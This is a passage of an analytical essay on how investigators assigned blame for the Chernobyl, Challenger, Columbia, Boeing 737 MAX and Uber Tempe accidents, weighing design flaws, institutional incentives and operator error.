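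Two features of this type of reactor, the RBMK, made the explosion possible. The first was its response to steam. Water in an RBMK absorbs some of the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going, and steam absorbs far fewer. More steam therefore meant more power, which made still more steam. Physicists measure the effect on the chain reaction in units of β, the small share of neutrons that emerge after a delay. While the total stays below 1β, any rise in power is slow enough to control, but above 1β power can multiply in a fraction of a second. The designers had calculated that losing all the water would add about 2β at first and then bring the total below zero, shutting the reactor down. Calculations made in 1980, 1985 and 1987 showed that losing the water would instead add 5β.

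The emergency rods were the other problem. A length of graphite hung below the absorbing part of each rod, and when the rod was fully raised, there was 1.25 metres of water beneath the graphite. The rods took 18 seconds to insert fully, and as each one came down, graphite replaced this water. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction at the bottom of the core sped up before the absorber arrived.

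The size of the effect depended on how much absorbing material was already in the core, which engineers expressed as an equivalent number of rods. With the equivalent of 30 rods, pressing the button slowed the reaction strongly. The crew probably had the equivalent of between 6 and 8, and according to calculations made after the accident, pressing the button with 7 accelerated the reaction for the first eight seconds.

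### An agreed account

Soviet experts presented their explanation at an IAEA meeting in Vienna in August 1986. Their working document was *The Accident at the Chernobyl' Nuclear Power Plant and Its Consequences* (1986), from the USSR State Committee on the Utilization of Atomic Energy. Material for it came from organisations including the Kurchatov Institute, which had been in charge of the science behind the RBMK, and the institute that had designed the reactor. The experts conceded that steam could increase the reaction. They wrote that the emergency rods' slow movement was "offset by their large number", and they did not mention the graphite effect.

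INSAG wrote its first report, INSAG-1, in the week after the meeting. The IAEA published it as the *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), and the agency's catalogue describes it as an "agreed report" prepared jointly with the Soviet experts. INSAG discussed the effect of steam but emphasized "strong violations of basic operating rules". It wrote that the operators had deliberately withdrawn most of the rods and switched off important safety systems. INSAG also warned that such a hurried report was unlikely to be correct in every detail. Six years later, the group admitted that it had found the Soviet explanation plausible and "made no attempt to generate alternative scenarios".

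This account suited people on both sides of the Cold War. It protected the Soviet institutes that had designed the reactor. In the West, according to an article in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, spokesmen for nuclear power had to reassure the public that no such accident could happen at home. They stressed how different the RBMK was from their own reactors and endorsed the Soviet emphasis on human error.

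### Why INSAG changed its mind

The first doubts arose in late 1986, when analysts tried to reproduce the power surge with the data published in Vienna and found the steam effect too weak to explain it easily. Some Western analysts suggested the rods as another mechanism, and Soviet experts acknowledged the rods' effect at a conference in 1987.

The more damaging evidence came from Soviet files. INSAG-7 reprints the 1991 report of a commission that the Soviet regulator set up in 1990 under Nikolai Shteynberg. The commission established that physicists had discovered the rod effect in late 1983, while starting up a reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania and the fourth reactor at Chernobyl. That December the Kurchatov Institute warned in a letter that an emergency shutdown could speed up the reaction. In February 1984 the chief designer wrote to all RBMK plants that he intended to limit the number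 of fully withdrawn rods to 150. Nobody changed the operating procedures or explained the danger to the crews. The memo about Davis-Besse had also described the mistake that operators would later make, and it too led to no new instructions.

The commission also checked the alleged violations against the written rules of 1986, which INSAG had been unable to do. INSAG then revised its own list.

| Allegation in 1986 | INSAG's finding in 1992 |
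|---|---|
| The rules forbade running the reactor below 700 megawatts | No such rule existed, although one should have. INSAG had relied on oral statements by Soviet experts |
| An operator's error caused the fall to 30 megawatts | There was probably no operator error as such |
| The crew broke the rules by switching off the emergency cooling | The chief engineer could authorise this and had done so. It did not affect the accident |
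| The crew blocked an automatic shutdown that would have saved the reactor | Procedures required them to block it at low power, and the shutdown might only have destroyed the reactor sooner |
| The crew disabled the protection against low water in the steam drums | They left it at the wrong setting, but it still worked |
| The crew left too little absorbing material in the core | They did, and it was more dangerous than INSAG had realised |

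The last violation is the most serious, but the crew could easily have committed it without knowing. The computer that calculated the figure was about 50 metres from the control desk, took 10 to 15 minutes to produce it, and became unreliable during the test. No alarm sounded when the figure fell too low. The operators knew there was a minimum, but they thought it was there to keep power evenly spread through the core, and nobody had told them that the emergency shutdown depended on it.

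Psychologists who studied the Chernobyl staff found them typical of the industry, and Shteynberg's commission concluded that they were "no better, but no worse" than staff elsewhere. The commission also described how the reactor could have reached a similar state without anyone breaking a rule. If an automatic system had cut the reactor from full power to 200–300 megawatts, the absorbing material could have fallen below the minimum in about an hour, and any attempt to shut the reactor down could then have had the same result. The comparison with other staff shows only that the crew were ordinary. The commission's scenario is stronger evidence against blaming the accident on carelessness, because it involves no mistakes by the crew.

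Some of the people behind the new account had a personal interest in it. Shteynberg had worked at Chernobyl. INSAG's claim that the fall to 30 megawatts was not an operator's error rested partly on a private communication from Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who had supervised the test. The letters of 1983 and 1984 are better evidence because they predate the accident.

INSAG still thought that the crew had acted with very poor judgement, and it most harshly criticised their decision to continue at 200 megawatts when the test plan required 700. It wrote that the crew "did not stop and think" but altered the test on the spot. Dyatlov thought that even this version contained errors. In Nuclear Engineering International in 1995, he complained that INSAG had repeated a false assumption about boiling in the core, which he had pointed out to the head of the IAEA in 1987.

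The physics also remained unsettled. Three Soviet computer models gave surges of roughly 3.5, 9 and 80 times the initial power, and none reproduced the alarms that instruments had recorded three seconds after the button was pressed. INSAG argued that the exact trigger hardly mattered, because several weaknesses in the design could each have caused such an accident. That is a sensible view for engineers, who should repair all of them, but the trigger matters more to a court trying an individual, which has to decide whether that person's act caused the explosion.

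### Safety culture

INSAG introduced the term "safety culture" in its 1986 report and devoted a booklet to it in 1991. The term referred to the dedication to safety that everyone involved with a nuclear plant should share, which INSAG thought depended mainly on managers' attitudes. The handling of emergency cooling at Chernobyl shows why the term was useful. The chief engineer had given permission to switch the cooling off for the test, but the staff left it off for about eleven hours while the reactor ran at half power. No single rule described what was wrong with that, and it probably made no difference to the accident, but INSAG took it as a sign of how lightly people treated protective systems.

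In 1992 INSAG applied the term "safety culture" much more widely, finding it deficient among the designers, builders and regulators "to no lesser extent" than among the operators. This was fairer to the crew, but a diagnosis of a whole national industry doesn't identify which decisions somebody should have made differently.

Shteynberg's commission reported that the designers had wanted to burn the fuel for longer, which was cheaper, and that this strengthened the dangerous steam effect. An early design from 1965 had 68 emergency rods, and its absorbers covered the whole height of the core. Chernobyl's fourth reactor had 24 emergency rods, and most of its absorbers were two metres shorter than the core. Until 1984 the nuclear regulator belonged to the ministry responsible for the reactor's design. The designers' safety report did not list the ways the reactor broke Soviet safety rules, and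 the regulators approved it anyway.

The commission also described a system of rewards and penalties at the plants that put electricity production first and encouraged operating staff to choose it over safety when the two conflicted. The commission thought this system had influenced the crew during the test, although it gave no figures for the bonuses. The Soviet Union had no rival power companies, so the pressure did not come from competition. Production targets in a state plan were enough to create misaligned incentives.

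### Prison sentences and new control rods

In July 1987 a Soviet court convicted six people. The plant's director, its chief engineer and Dyatlov each received ten years in a labour camp, and the other three received shorter sentences. No designer stood trial. Shteynberg's commission contrasted this with Three Mile Island, where prosecutors had not charged the operator Edward Frederick for his mistakes. Frederick later wrote that no operator should face "a situation which an engineer has not previously analysed".

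The Soviet authorities began redesigning the reactors almost immediately, although the official explanation blamed the operators and would have justified only retraining and disciplining them. Government investigators had received reports of defects in the reactor by early June 1986, more than two months before the meeting in Vienna. Later that year, the Kurchatov Institute concluded in a report that only an explanation involving the graphite on the rods fit the data.

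The changes to the remaining RBMK reactors addressed the weaknesses that the official account had played down:

- Engineers put 80 to 90 extra absorbers into each core and switched to more enriched fuel, which reduced the steam effect from about 5β to about 1β.
- New rods removed the water beneath the graphite, and the time for full insertion fell from 18 seconds to 12.
- A separate system of 24 fast rods could enter the core in under 2.5 seconds.
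- The control room received a display of the amount of absorbing material in the core, and the minimum for continued operation rose from the equivalent of 15 rods to 30.
- Operators now needed two keys to bypass the emergency protection, and a new rule set the 700-megawatt limit that had not existed in 1986.

INSAG reported most of these measures as things it "has been told", so it had not checked them all itself. But the Soviet engineers had plainly acted on a different explanation from the one their government gave in public. Shteynberg's commission likewise argued that such extensive changes to the reactor made little sense if only its operators had been at fault.

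The official account did influence the response outside engineering. It determined who went to prison, and it left foreign experts unaware of the flaw in the control rods when they wrote their first report. It also drew attention away from how the industry was run. The commission found in 1991 that most Soviet plants still had the incentive system that favoured production. The government had reorganised the regulator but had not given it enough legal power, money or staff. No single organisation bore full responsibility for a plant's safety, which left what the commission called "dangerous facilities for which no one is responsible". Ministries made the important decisions, and after repeated reorganisations some of the bodies that had made them no longer existed.

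## Challenger and the Boeing 737 MAX: schedule, competition and the search for a culprit

Three months before the explosion at Chernobyl, NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger after an unusually cold night. It broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, and all seven astronauts died. Investigators agreed on which part had failed, but not on why competent people had kept approving flights with it. Their explanations supported different reforms, and the loss of a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003 suggested that some of those reforms had not worked well enough.

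Boeing, whose 737 MAX airliner crashed in October 2018 and again in March 2019, faced pressure from a commercial rival. The Soviet nuclear industry had no such rival, and the pressure on NASA came mostly from a launch schedule it had promised to the government and its customers.

### A seal that had to close in time

A shuttle took off with the help of two solid-fuel boosters, each made of segments joined end to end. Morton Thiokol, the Utah contractor that made the boosters, relied on two rubber O-rings to keep hot gas from escaping through each joint. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* traced the disaster to failed seals in the joint between the two lower segments of the right-hand booster.

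The rings had to seal within a fraction of a second. At ignition, gas pressure pushed the first ring into place but also forced the joint slightly open. Thiokol's engineers expected a ring to keep contact with the metal for the first 170 milliseconds, but they were much less confident that it would seal between 170 and 330 milliseconds. Cold weather slowed the ring by hardening the rubber and thickening the grease around it. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, compared the effect to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

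The original design did not allow for any damage to the O-rings, yet hot gas eroded them on several flights. In December 1982 NASA stopped counting on the second ring as a backup and listed the seal among the parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle. One of the worst leaks came in January 1985, on a shuttle that had stood on the launch pad through three very cold nights. Gas passed the first ring and turned the grease between the two rings jet black. Thiokol calculated that the rings had been at 53°F (12°C), the lowest of any flight up to then.

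Later that year, gas eroded the second ring in another joint. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, responded by placing a launch constraint on later flights, which is a formal hold that a manager can waive. He then waived it for six flights in a row.

### The eve of the launch

On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at the planned launch time the next morning. That evening, 34 people at Thiokol, Marshall and the Kennedy Space Center in Florida discussed the cold by telephone. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended that NASA not launch with O-rings colder than 53°F, because nobody had experience below that temperature.

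The NASA managers attacked Boisjoly's reasoning, arguing that cold could not be the only cause because a flight in October 1985 had leaked at 75°F (24°C). Boisjoly answered that the leak on the cold flight had been much worse, but he couldn't quantify the danger when asked. He and a colleague had been trying to get better data since October. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation but would not launch against it. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights under the existing rules. He said the new rule might prevent NASA from launching until April.

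Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to confer and took about thirty. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, argued again for a delay, using a sketch and photographs of the blackened grease. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, then said that management had to decide, and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund and two other managers agreed to launch without polling the engineers. They reasoned that the first ring could survive three times the worst erosion seen, and that the second would seal if the first did not. The second argument relied on a backup that NASA had stopped counting on in 1982. When a NASA manager asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, nobody spoke.

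Lund later tried to explain why he had changed his mind. In earlier reviews, Thiokol had always had to show NASA that its boosters were ready to fly. That evening, he testified, his team had found itself trying to prove that the booster would not work, and could not do so.

This reversal of the burden of proof was enough to change the decision. No shuttle had flown with rings below 53°F, so Thiokol could show neither that the seal would hold at 26°F nor that it would fail. That lack of evidence would have kept the shuttle on the ground under the usual standard, but allowed it to fly under the one Lund described.

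### Poor communication or poor judgement

The Rogers Commission called the launch decision flawed and emphasised that the most senior officials had not known about the launch constraint, the six waivers or the engineers' objections. Shortly after the teleconference, Mulloy telephoned Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, to tell him that bad weather might prevent ships from recovering the boosters, but he did not mention the O-rings. The commission saw this as part of a tendency among Marshall's managers to keep serious problems to themselves.

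The commission also found that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position to accommodate "a major customer". This was its most direct charge of misaligned incentives, but the testimony about it was mixed. Mason said that the NASA managers' remarks had made little difference to him, and Lund described confusion about who had to prove what. Boisjoly thought his managers had been under a lot of pressure, but admitted that he could not speak for them. The managers had obvious reasons to deny putting a customer before safety, so their denials are weak evidence. Still, the finding depends heavily on how one interprets the reversal itself.

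The evidence of schedule pressure is stronger, because most of it consists of plans and working hours from before the accident. NASA aimed to make 24 flights a year by 1990. It managed nine in 1985, with difficulty, and had scheduled 15 for 1986. The Rogers Commission described an organisation that could not keep up:

- Overtime reached almost 28% in some parts of the Kennedy Space Center, and many contract employees worked 72 hours a week or more.
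- On 6 January 1986, fatigue contributed to a serious loss of liquid oxygen less than five minutes before a planned launch.
- NASA generally agreed when customers asked to change their launch dates, and never charged the penalties to which it was entitled. One request to delay a satellite changed the cargo of four flights.
- Two crews due to fly later in 1986 would have had to complete their training in just over 30 hours each in the simulator, which the astronaut Henry Hartsfield called "ridiculous".

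These facts show that NASA was overstretched, but not that anyone at the teleconference knowingly put the schedule above the astronauts' lives. The commission wrote only that commitments to customers "may occasionally have obscured engineering concerns".

Congress's own inquiry, the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986), was blunter about the schedule. It found that the drive for 24 flights a year had directly contributed to unsafe launches, and that NASA's contracts mostly rewarded contractors for meeting cost and schedule requirements. The committee also accepted that Congress, including the committee itself, had helped create the pressure by expecting a reliable schedule at internationally competitive prices.

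However, the committee concluded that the underlying problem was several years of poor technical decisions by senior people at NASA and Thiokol, not poor communication. Shuttle managers at every level had received information about the faulty joint, and headquarters had received at least one detailed briefing. Nobody had suggested grounding the fleet, and NASA had chosen to keep flying while it worked through a 27-month repair programme.

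Both inquiries may be partly right, since an official could have known the rings were eroding without knowing that engineers feared the cold. But their findings imply different remedies. New reporting lines help when a warning fails to reach the people who can act on it, but do much less when those people have received it and decided it is unimportant.

### How damage became normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan tried to explain how experienced people had come to think the damage unimportant. Her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) introduced the term normalisation of deviance.

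The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how engineers came to accept O-ring damage. When they first found damage that the design did not allow for, they analysed it, concluded that the joint could tolerate it, and approved further flights. When the damage recurred, they took it as a sign that the joint was behaving as they had predicted. When worse damage caused no disaster, they widened the range they considered safe. At each stage a formal review approved the result, and later reviewers relied on the earlier approvals. Several flights without damage usually followed a bad one, and engineers examined the incidents one at a time, so the trend was hard to see.

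The earlier successes were also weaker evidence than they seemed. If every launch had carried a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, the probability of 24 safe flights in a row would still have been about 38% (0.96²⁴). None of those flights had tested the O-rings below 53°F.

Vaughan argued against the picture of managers as "amoral calculators" who knowingly trade safety for other benefits. She found that the managers had largely followed NASA's rules. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) extends her theory to AI companies and stresses that, in her account, the people who authorised the launch sincerely believed it was safe.

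Much of the testimony supports her. Mulloy pointed out that no launch rule set a minimum temperature for the joint, so he needed no waiver for the cold and could settle the matter at his own level. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at Kennedy, told him that the booster was qualified only for temperatures between 40 and 90°F. Mulloy replied that the lower limit applied to the average temperature of the fuel, which was still 55°F. McDonald thought this absurd, because such a large mass of fuel would stay warm for hours in any weather. Mulloy's reading met the written requirement but didn't account for the temperature of the rings. Even his six waivers set a constraint aside in a way the rules permitted.

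The House Committee on Science and Technology agreed that NASA had conducted the main readiness review according to procedure, but thought that Mulloy's superior, Stanley Reinartz, may have broken a directive by not reporting the teleconference to headquarters. Boisjoly, Thompson and McDonald had not come to see the damage as normal, and all three argued against the launch on the night of the teleconference. Vaughan's theory explains well why the managers found these objections unconvincing, but it is less useful for deciding how much blame the managers deserve for overriding them.

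The substitution test is difficult to apply for the same reason. William Lucas, the director of Marshall, testified that he would have objected to the launch if he had known that nearly all of Thiokol's engineers opposed it. If so, a different manager might have decided differently. But Lucas was speaking after the disaster, and he had heard on the morning of the launch that some people at Thiokol had initially advised against launching below 53°F. He had accepted the signed document showing that the company had changed its mind.

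### New managers or new standards of evidence

The Rogers Commission recommended a redesigned joint, a flight rate that matched NASA's resources, and an end to the country's reliance on the shuttle as its main launcher. Several other recommendations concerned who was in charge and who reported to whom. The commission wanted the programme manager to control the money and work that had bypassed his office, and it wanted NASA to create a safety office whose head would report directly to the Administrator.

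The commission also observed that fewer astronauts than before held management positions. NASA's response, *Implementation of the Recommendations*, announced that Richard Truly, a former astronaut, now headed the office responsible for space flight. The press also focused on people and structure. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Blames Shuttle Disaster on Poor Design, Management* listed overhauling NASA's management first among the recommendations, and another Los Angeles Times report (1986) noted that the commission had singled out Mulloy for especially harsh criticism.

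If Vaughan is right, replacing managers is not enough, because the new ones inherit the old list of acceptable risks. NASA would also have to change how it weighed evidence of danger. Reviewers would look at anomalies as a series and treat each successful flight as evidence only about the conditions in which it took place. Anyone who wanted to launch in new conditions would have to show that it was safe. If an engineer had a serious concern but no numbers to support it, that would be a reason to wait for a test.

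The commission did tell NASA to re-examine all the most critical parts and to track how their performance changed over time. But a new director or office is easier to announce, and easier for outsiders to check, than a change in what counts as a good argument at a meeting.

### Columbia and the return of old habits

In January 2003 a large piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's external fuel tank and struck the left wing 81.9 seconds into the flight. The shuttle and its crew were lost on their return to Earth. The former astronaut Sally Ride, who served on both the Rogers Commission and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, noticed "echoes" of Challenger.

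NASA came to accept foam strikes much as it had accepted O-ring damage. The design did not allow for foam strikes, but over many flights NASA began to treat them as a maintenance problem. In October 2002 a large piece of foam damaged part of a booster. Managers gave the incident a lower classification than earlier ones of its kind, set the deadline for a solution after the next launch, and then postponed it until after Columbia's flight.

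A reform made after Challenger helped make foam strikes seem normal. NASA had introduced the labels "in-family" and "out-of-family" so that engineers would give more attention to unfamiliar problems, but it classed foam strikes as in-family, so they received less attention.

While Columbia was in orbit, engineers wanted military cameras to photograph the wing. The accident board later counted three requests for images and eight missed opportunities to discover the damage. Managers asked the engineers to show a "mandatory need" for the pictures but didn't explain how to do so. As in 1986, the engineers had to prove that the shuttle was in danger, but now they needed the photographs to prove it.

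The engineers also made mistakes. They estimated the damage with a mathematical model called Crater, although the impact was 400 times outside the model's validated range. Crater predicted that the foam might have penetrated the wing's protection, but the engineers argued that the real damage would be less severe.

Columbia is the closest test we have of the idea that better communication would have saved Challenger. Nobody had invited a safety representative to the 1986 teleconference, whereas in 2003 safety staff attended the relevant meetings, where they "simply listened and concurred". The Challenger engineers' objections had stayed within a small group, but hundreds of NASA employees received a video of the Columbia foam strike by email soon after the launch, and managers still thought it posed no danger. Some information was lost before it reached those managers, including the engineers'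 doubts about their own analysis, but they knew that foam had hit the shuttle.

The board also found that NASA had made many of the changes recommended in 1986 and that later managers had undone them. Under pressure to save money, they had passed more work to contractors and cut the staff who supervised it. One person held at least three safety positions. The board concluded that NASA had never fixed the causes of the institutional failure behind Challenger. It is hard to judge whether the new safety structure would have worked if NASA had kept paying for it, because NASA weakened it before Columbia's last flight.

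The board discouraged readers from blaming a few managers. It said that individuals remain accountable for their actions, but that "retirements, resignations, or transferring personnel" would not solve NASA's problems. It told the White House and Congress to take responsibility for the budgets and deadlines they had imposed. It also said it had recommended changes to the organisation and its culture because it expected the agency's new vigilance to fade.

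The board's support for normalisation of deviance is less independent than it may appear, because Vaughan largely wrote the chapter that compares the two accidents, as NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) notes. The staff cuts, the postponed deadline and the refused photographs are matters of record and do not depend on her theory. The comparison also includes a difference that she could easily have left out, which is that the O-ring engineers had documented their growing worry, while the board found no similar documents about foam.

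### From a rival's aircraft to a single sensor

Boeing developed the 737 MAX in response to Airbus's A320neo. According to Barkett and colleagues, who draw on a congressional investigation and other accounts, Airbus's announcement left Boeing to choose between designing a new aircraft and modifying the existing 737. Modification was quicker and cheaper. Boeing could also seek to have the modified aircraft certified as a variant of the 737, so that airlines could avoid expensive simulator training for their pilots.

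Boeing fitted larger engines to an airframe not designed for them, which changed how the aircraft handled. To compensate, it added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which could push the nose down. At first MCAS was supposed to act only in rare situations when the nose was pitched steeply upward. During development Boeing gave it more power over the aircraft and let it rely on a single angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle at which air meets the wing. Each change was judged acceptable, much as NASA had approved each new level of damage to the O-rings.

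On Lion Air Flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, faulty sensor data made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly, and the pilots could not override it in time.

The aim of avoiding simulator training also gave Boeing a reason to present MCAS to pilots and regulators as a minor change. If regulators or airlines had considered the software important enough to need training, the new aircraft would have lost part of its commercial advantage. Airlines saved money on training and Boeing had a more attractive product, while passengers and crews carried much of the risk. The Hand formula is supposed to correct this kind of externality.

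A regulator can also correct it, but the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) depended on Boeing for much of its information. Boeing employees acting as the agency's authorised representatives did much of the safety analysis. The congressional investigation found that FAA managers had overruled agency engineers who raised concerns about certification. Barkett and colleagues conclude that trust built up over decades had replaced independent checks.

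### Pilots, an employee and the company

Some people blamed the pilots soon after the crashes. This explanation resembles the first accounts of Three Mile Island, and similar evidence counts against it. Two crews from different airlines faced the same malfunction less than five months apart, and neither could stop it. Two crews are too few to prove that any competent crew would have failed, but investigators could check this with the substitution test in a simulator. Even if a better crew might have saved the aircraft, pilot error cannot explain why one faulty sensor could make the software repeatedly push the nose down.

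US prosecutors charged Mark Forkner, a Boeing test pilot, who was acquitted in 2022. They also brought a criminal case against Boeing, which led to settlements. Forkner's acquittal means that prosecutors failed to prove the crime they had charged. It doesn't establish how careful he was, and it is weak evidence of who was responsible for the design. A conviction would not have settled that either, because no single test pilot had the authority to decide to modify the 737 or to rely on one sensor.

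A penalty against the company addresses the incentive more directly, since the company gained from the cheaper and faster option. Its size determines whether it deters similar choices. If managers expect a shortcut to earn $1 billion and think there is a one in ten chance of a penalty, the penalty has to exceed $10 billion to make the shortcut unprofitable on average. Harm to the company's reputation and sales would reduce the penalty needed.

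The possible remedies differ in whom they act on and in what they leave unchanged.

| Target | Remedy | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots | Simulator training in recognising and stopping a false MCAS command | Software that acts on one faulty sensor |
| Employee | Prosecution, as in Forkner's case | The commercial aim of avoiding training, which the next employee also has to serve |
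| Firm | Criminal penalties and settlements | Safety analysis by the manufacturer's own staff |
| Certification law | Safety analysis by people who do not work for the manufacturer, and a ban on critical software that depends on one sensor | Competition to deliver sooner, although no manufacturer could gain time by skipping these checks |

Barkett and colleagues favour the last kind of remedy. They argue that a company needs both a strong safety culture and independent outside oversight.

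### Telling market pressure from bad management

Managers in every organisation have deadlines, so a deadline alone is little evidence that schedule pressure caused an accident. An investigator has to find out whether people would have acted differently without it.

There is good evidence that Challenger's managers were willing to lose time. They called off the launch on 27 January because of crosswinds, hours before the teleconference. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also noted that NASA had stopped flying for months at a time over faults it considered serious, such as defective wiring. These delays would be hard to explain if the schedule had simply overridden safety.

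The schedule seems to have mattered earlier, when NASA decided which problems to fund and test. Engineers had wanted data on cold O-rings since 1985, but the work was low priority because managers considered the damage tolerable and another such cold spell unlikely. By the evening of the teleconference, the lack of data had become an argument for launching. Records of postponed tests and rejected budget requests are therefore better evidence of production pressure than memories of the tone of the call.

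Explaining Thiokol's motives requires different evidence. It has to show what the company's managers thought they would lose by opposing the launch. A memo about the next contract, written before the launch, would support the commission's finding that Thiokol reversed its position to accommodate a major customer. Hardy's statement that he would not launch against the contractor's advice is evidence against that finding, because it means Thiokol could have stopped the launch by repeating its original recommendation.

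The role of competition is clearer in the 737 MAX case, at least at the start. Boeing faced its choice because of the A320neo, and the option it took offered savings in time, money and training. But a rival's aircraft does not by itself explain the single sensor. If Boeing's records showed that managers had rejected a proposed second sensor because it would cause delay or lead to simulator training, that would be strong evidence of misaligned incentives. If they showed that nobody had properly considered what a failed sensor would do, the better explanation would be poor engineering management, which can occur in a company without competitors.

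The FAA had no aircraft to sell, so competition can explain its managers' decisions only indirectly, through their dependence on Boeing or their wish to help it. Comparing how the FAA and Boeing handled aircraft that faced no urgent rival could help separate the explanations. If they accepted similar weaknesses in those aircraft, competition from the A320neo would explain why Boeing modified the 737, but not why Boeing and the FAA accepted a design that could fail because of one faulty sensor.

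## Driving automation: the Uber crash in Tempe and the Tesla crash in Key Largo

Cars with driving automation failed to stop in two American crashes, in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 and in Key Largo, Florida, in 2019. The pilots of the two 737 MAX aircraft were fighting software that acted when it should not have, but in each of these crashes the person responsible for watching the road was looking down. Most people would call both drivers careless, so the cases show how much is left to explain after investigators have found a careless person.

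### The last six seconds in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system hit her at 39 mph and killed her. Rafaela Vasquez, the operator in the driver's seat, was there to take over if the system made a mistake.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the Tempe crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

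| Seconds before impact | Software's classification of Herzberg | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Stationary and moving along the next lane by turns |
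| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the software detects an emergency and holds back the brakes for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | An alarm sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | Vasquez turns the steering wheel |

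The sensors detected Herzberg in good time, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded her earlier positions, which would have shown that she was walking steadily across the road. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lanes and that unknown objects would stay still. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. Uber's trainers, however, used motorised dummies to prepare operators for this hazard, and operators routinely encountered such pedestrians on the road.

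The one-second delay was also deliberate. Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason, so the software waited before braking hard, while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It gave the operator no warning during that second, in which the car travelled nearly 19 metres. If a crash was unavoidable after the delay, the software would not brake hard to soften the impact.

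Volvo had fitted the car with its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians. Uber switched it off whenever the experimental system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had a reason to want a good result. But Thatcham, a British research centre, recreated the crash on a closed course with a standard Volvo, which either avoided the dummy or slowed down a lot before hitting it.

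### What the operator did

Vasquez had put her phone at the bottom of the centre console, where it streamed a television show for the whole trip. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, including once for 26.5 seconds. In the last three minutes, she looked down 23 times. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before it. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its records showed no such use.

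An attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The street lighting was good enough and nothing blocked the view. The NTSB estimated that such an operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react.

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person. Uber said that a new tablet had made the recording easier and that the change allowed it to run more test cars. Fortune (2019) noted that other companies, such as General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two people. The second person had also helped watch the road, and Vasquez might not have played a television show in front of a colleague.

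A camera inside the car recorded the operator, but supervisors seldom watched the footage, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Uber still caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018, of whom it retrained nine and dismissed nine. Vasquez was not among them, and had earned a reward for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

Someone could have used the recordings for an unusually direct substitution test, taking a random sample of trips by operators working alone and counting how many operators looked away for as long as Vasquez did. The NTSB reported no such count. The 18 known cases show that other operators also broke the phone rules, but the checks were too rare to show how common this was.

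According to the NTSB, Vasquez's distraction was "a typical effect of automation complacency", the tendency of people to pay less attention to an automated system that rarely fails. As the system improves, people become worse at noticing its failures. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times in automated mode. Complacency explains well why an operator's attention drifts, but it is a less convincing explanation of why she streamed a television show. The streaming began at 9:16 p.m., a few minutes before the car reached the public road, so boredom on that trip cannot have caused it. Dozens of uneventful trips may have made streaming seem safe, as repeated flights with damaged O-rings made the damage seem safe at NASA, but she still chose to break a rule she could easily have kept.

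### Probable cause and criminal guilt

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the "failure of the vehicle operator to monitor the driving environment" and the driving system, because her phone distracted her. It then listed contributing factors:

- Uber assessed safety risks inadequately, supervised its operators ineffectively and lacked adequate measures against automation complacency. The NTSB attributed all of this to an inadequate safety culture.
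- Arizona's transport department did not oversee the testing of automated vehicles sufficiently.
- Herzberg was impaired by drugs and crossed outside a crosswalk.

Uber's testing unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division and no formal safety plan. Its head of operations also served as safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management. Arizona did not require companies to apply for permission or submit a safety plan as long as a person sat in the car.

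The NTSB listed the operator first among the causes, but it addressed none of its six recommendations to operators. Two went to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, two to Arizona, one to the association of state motor vehicle administrators and one to Uber. This is consistent if the probable cause is the failure closest to the crash and the recommendations are meant to prevent the next one. But a newspaper reader who sees only the probable cause will learn that the operator was looking at her phone, and not what the NTSB wanted changed.

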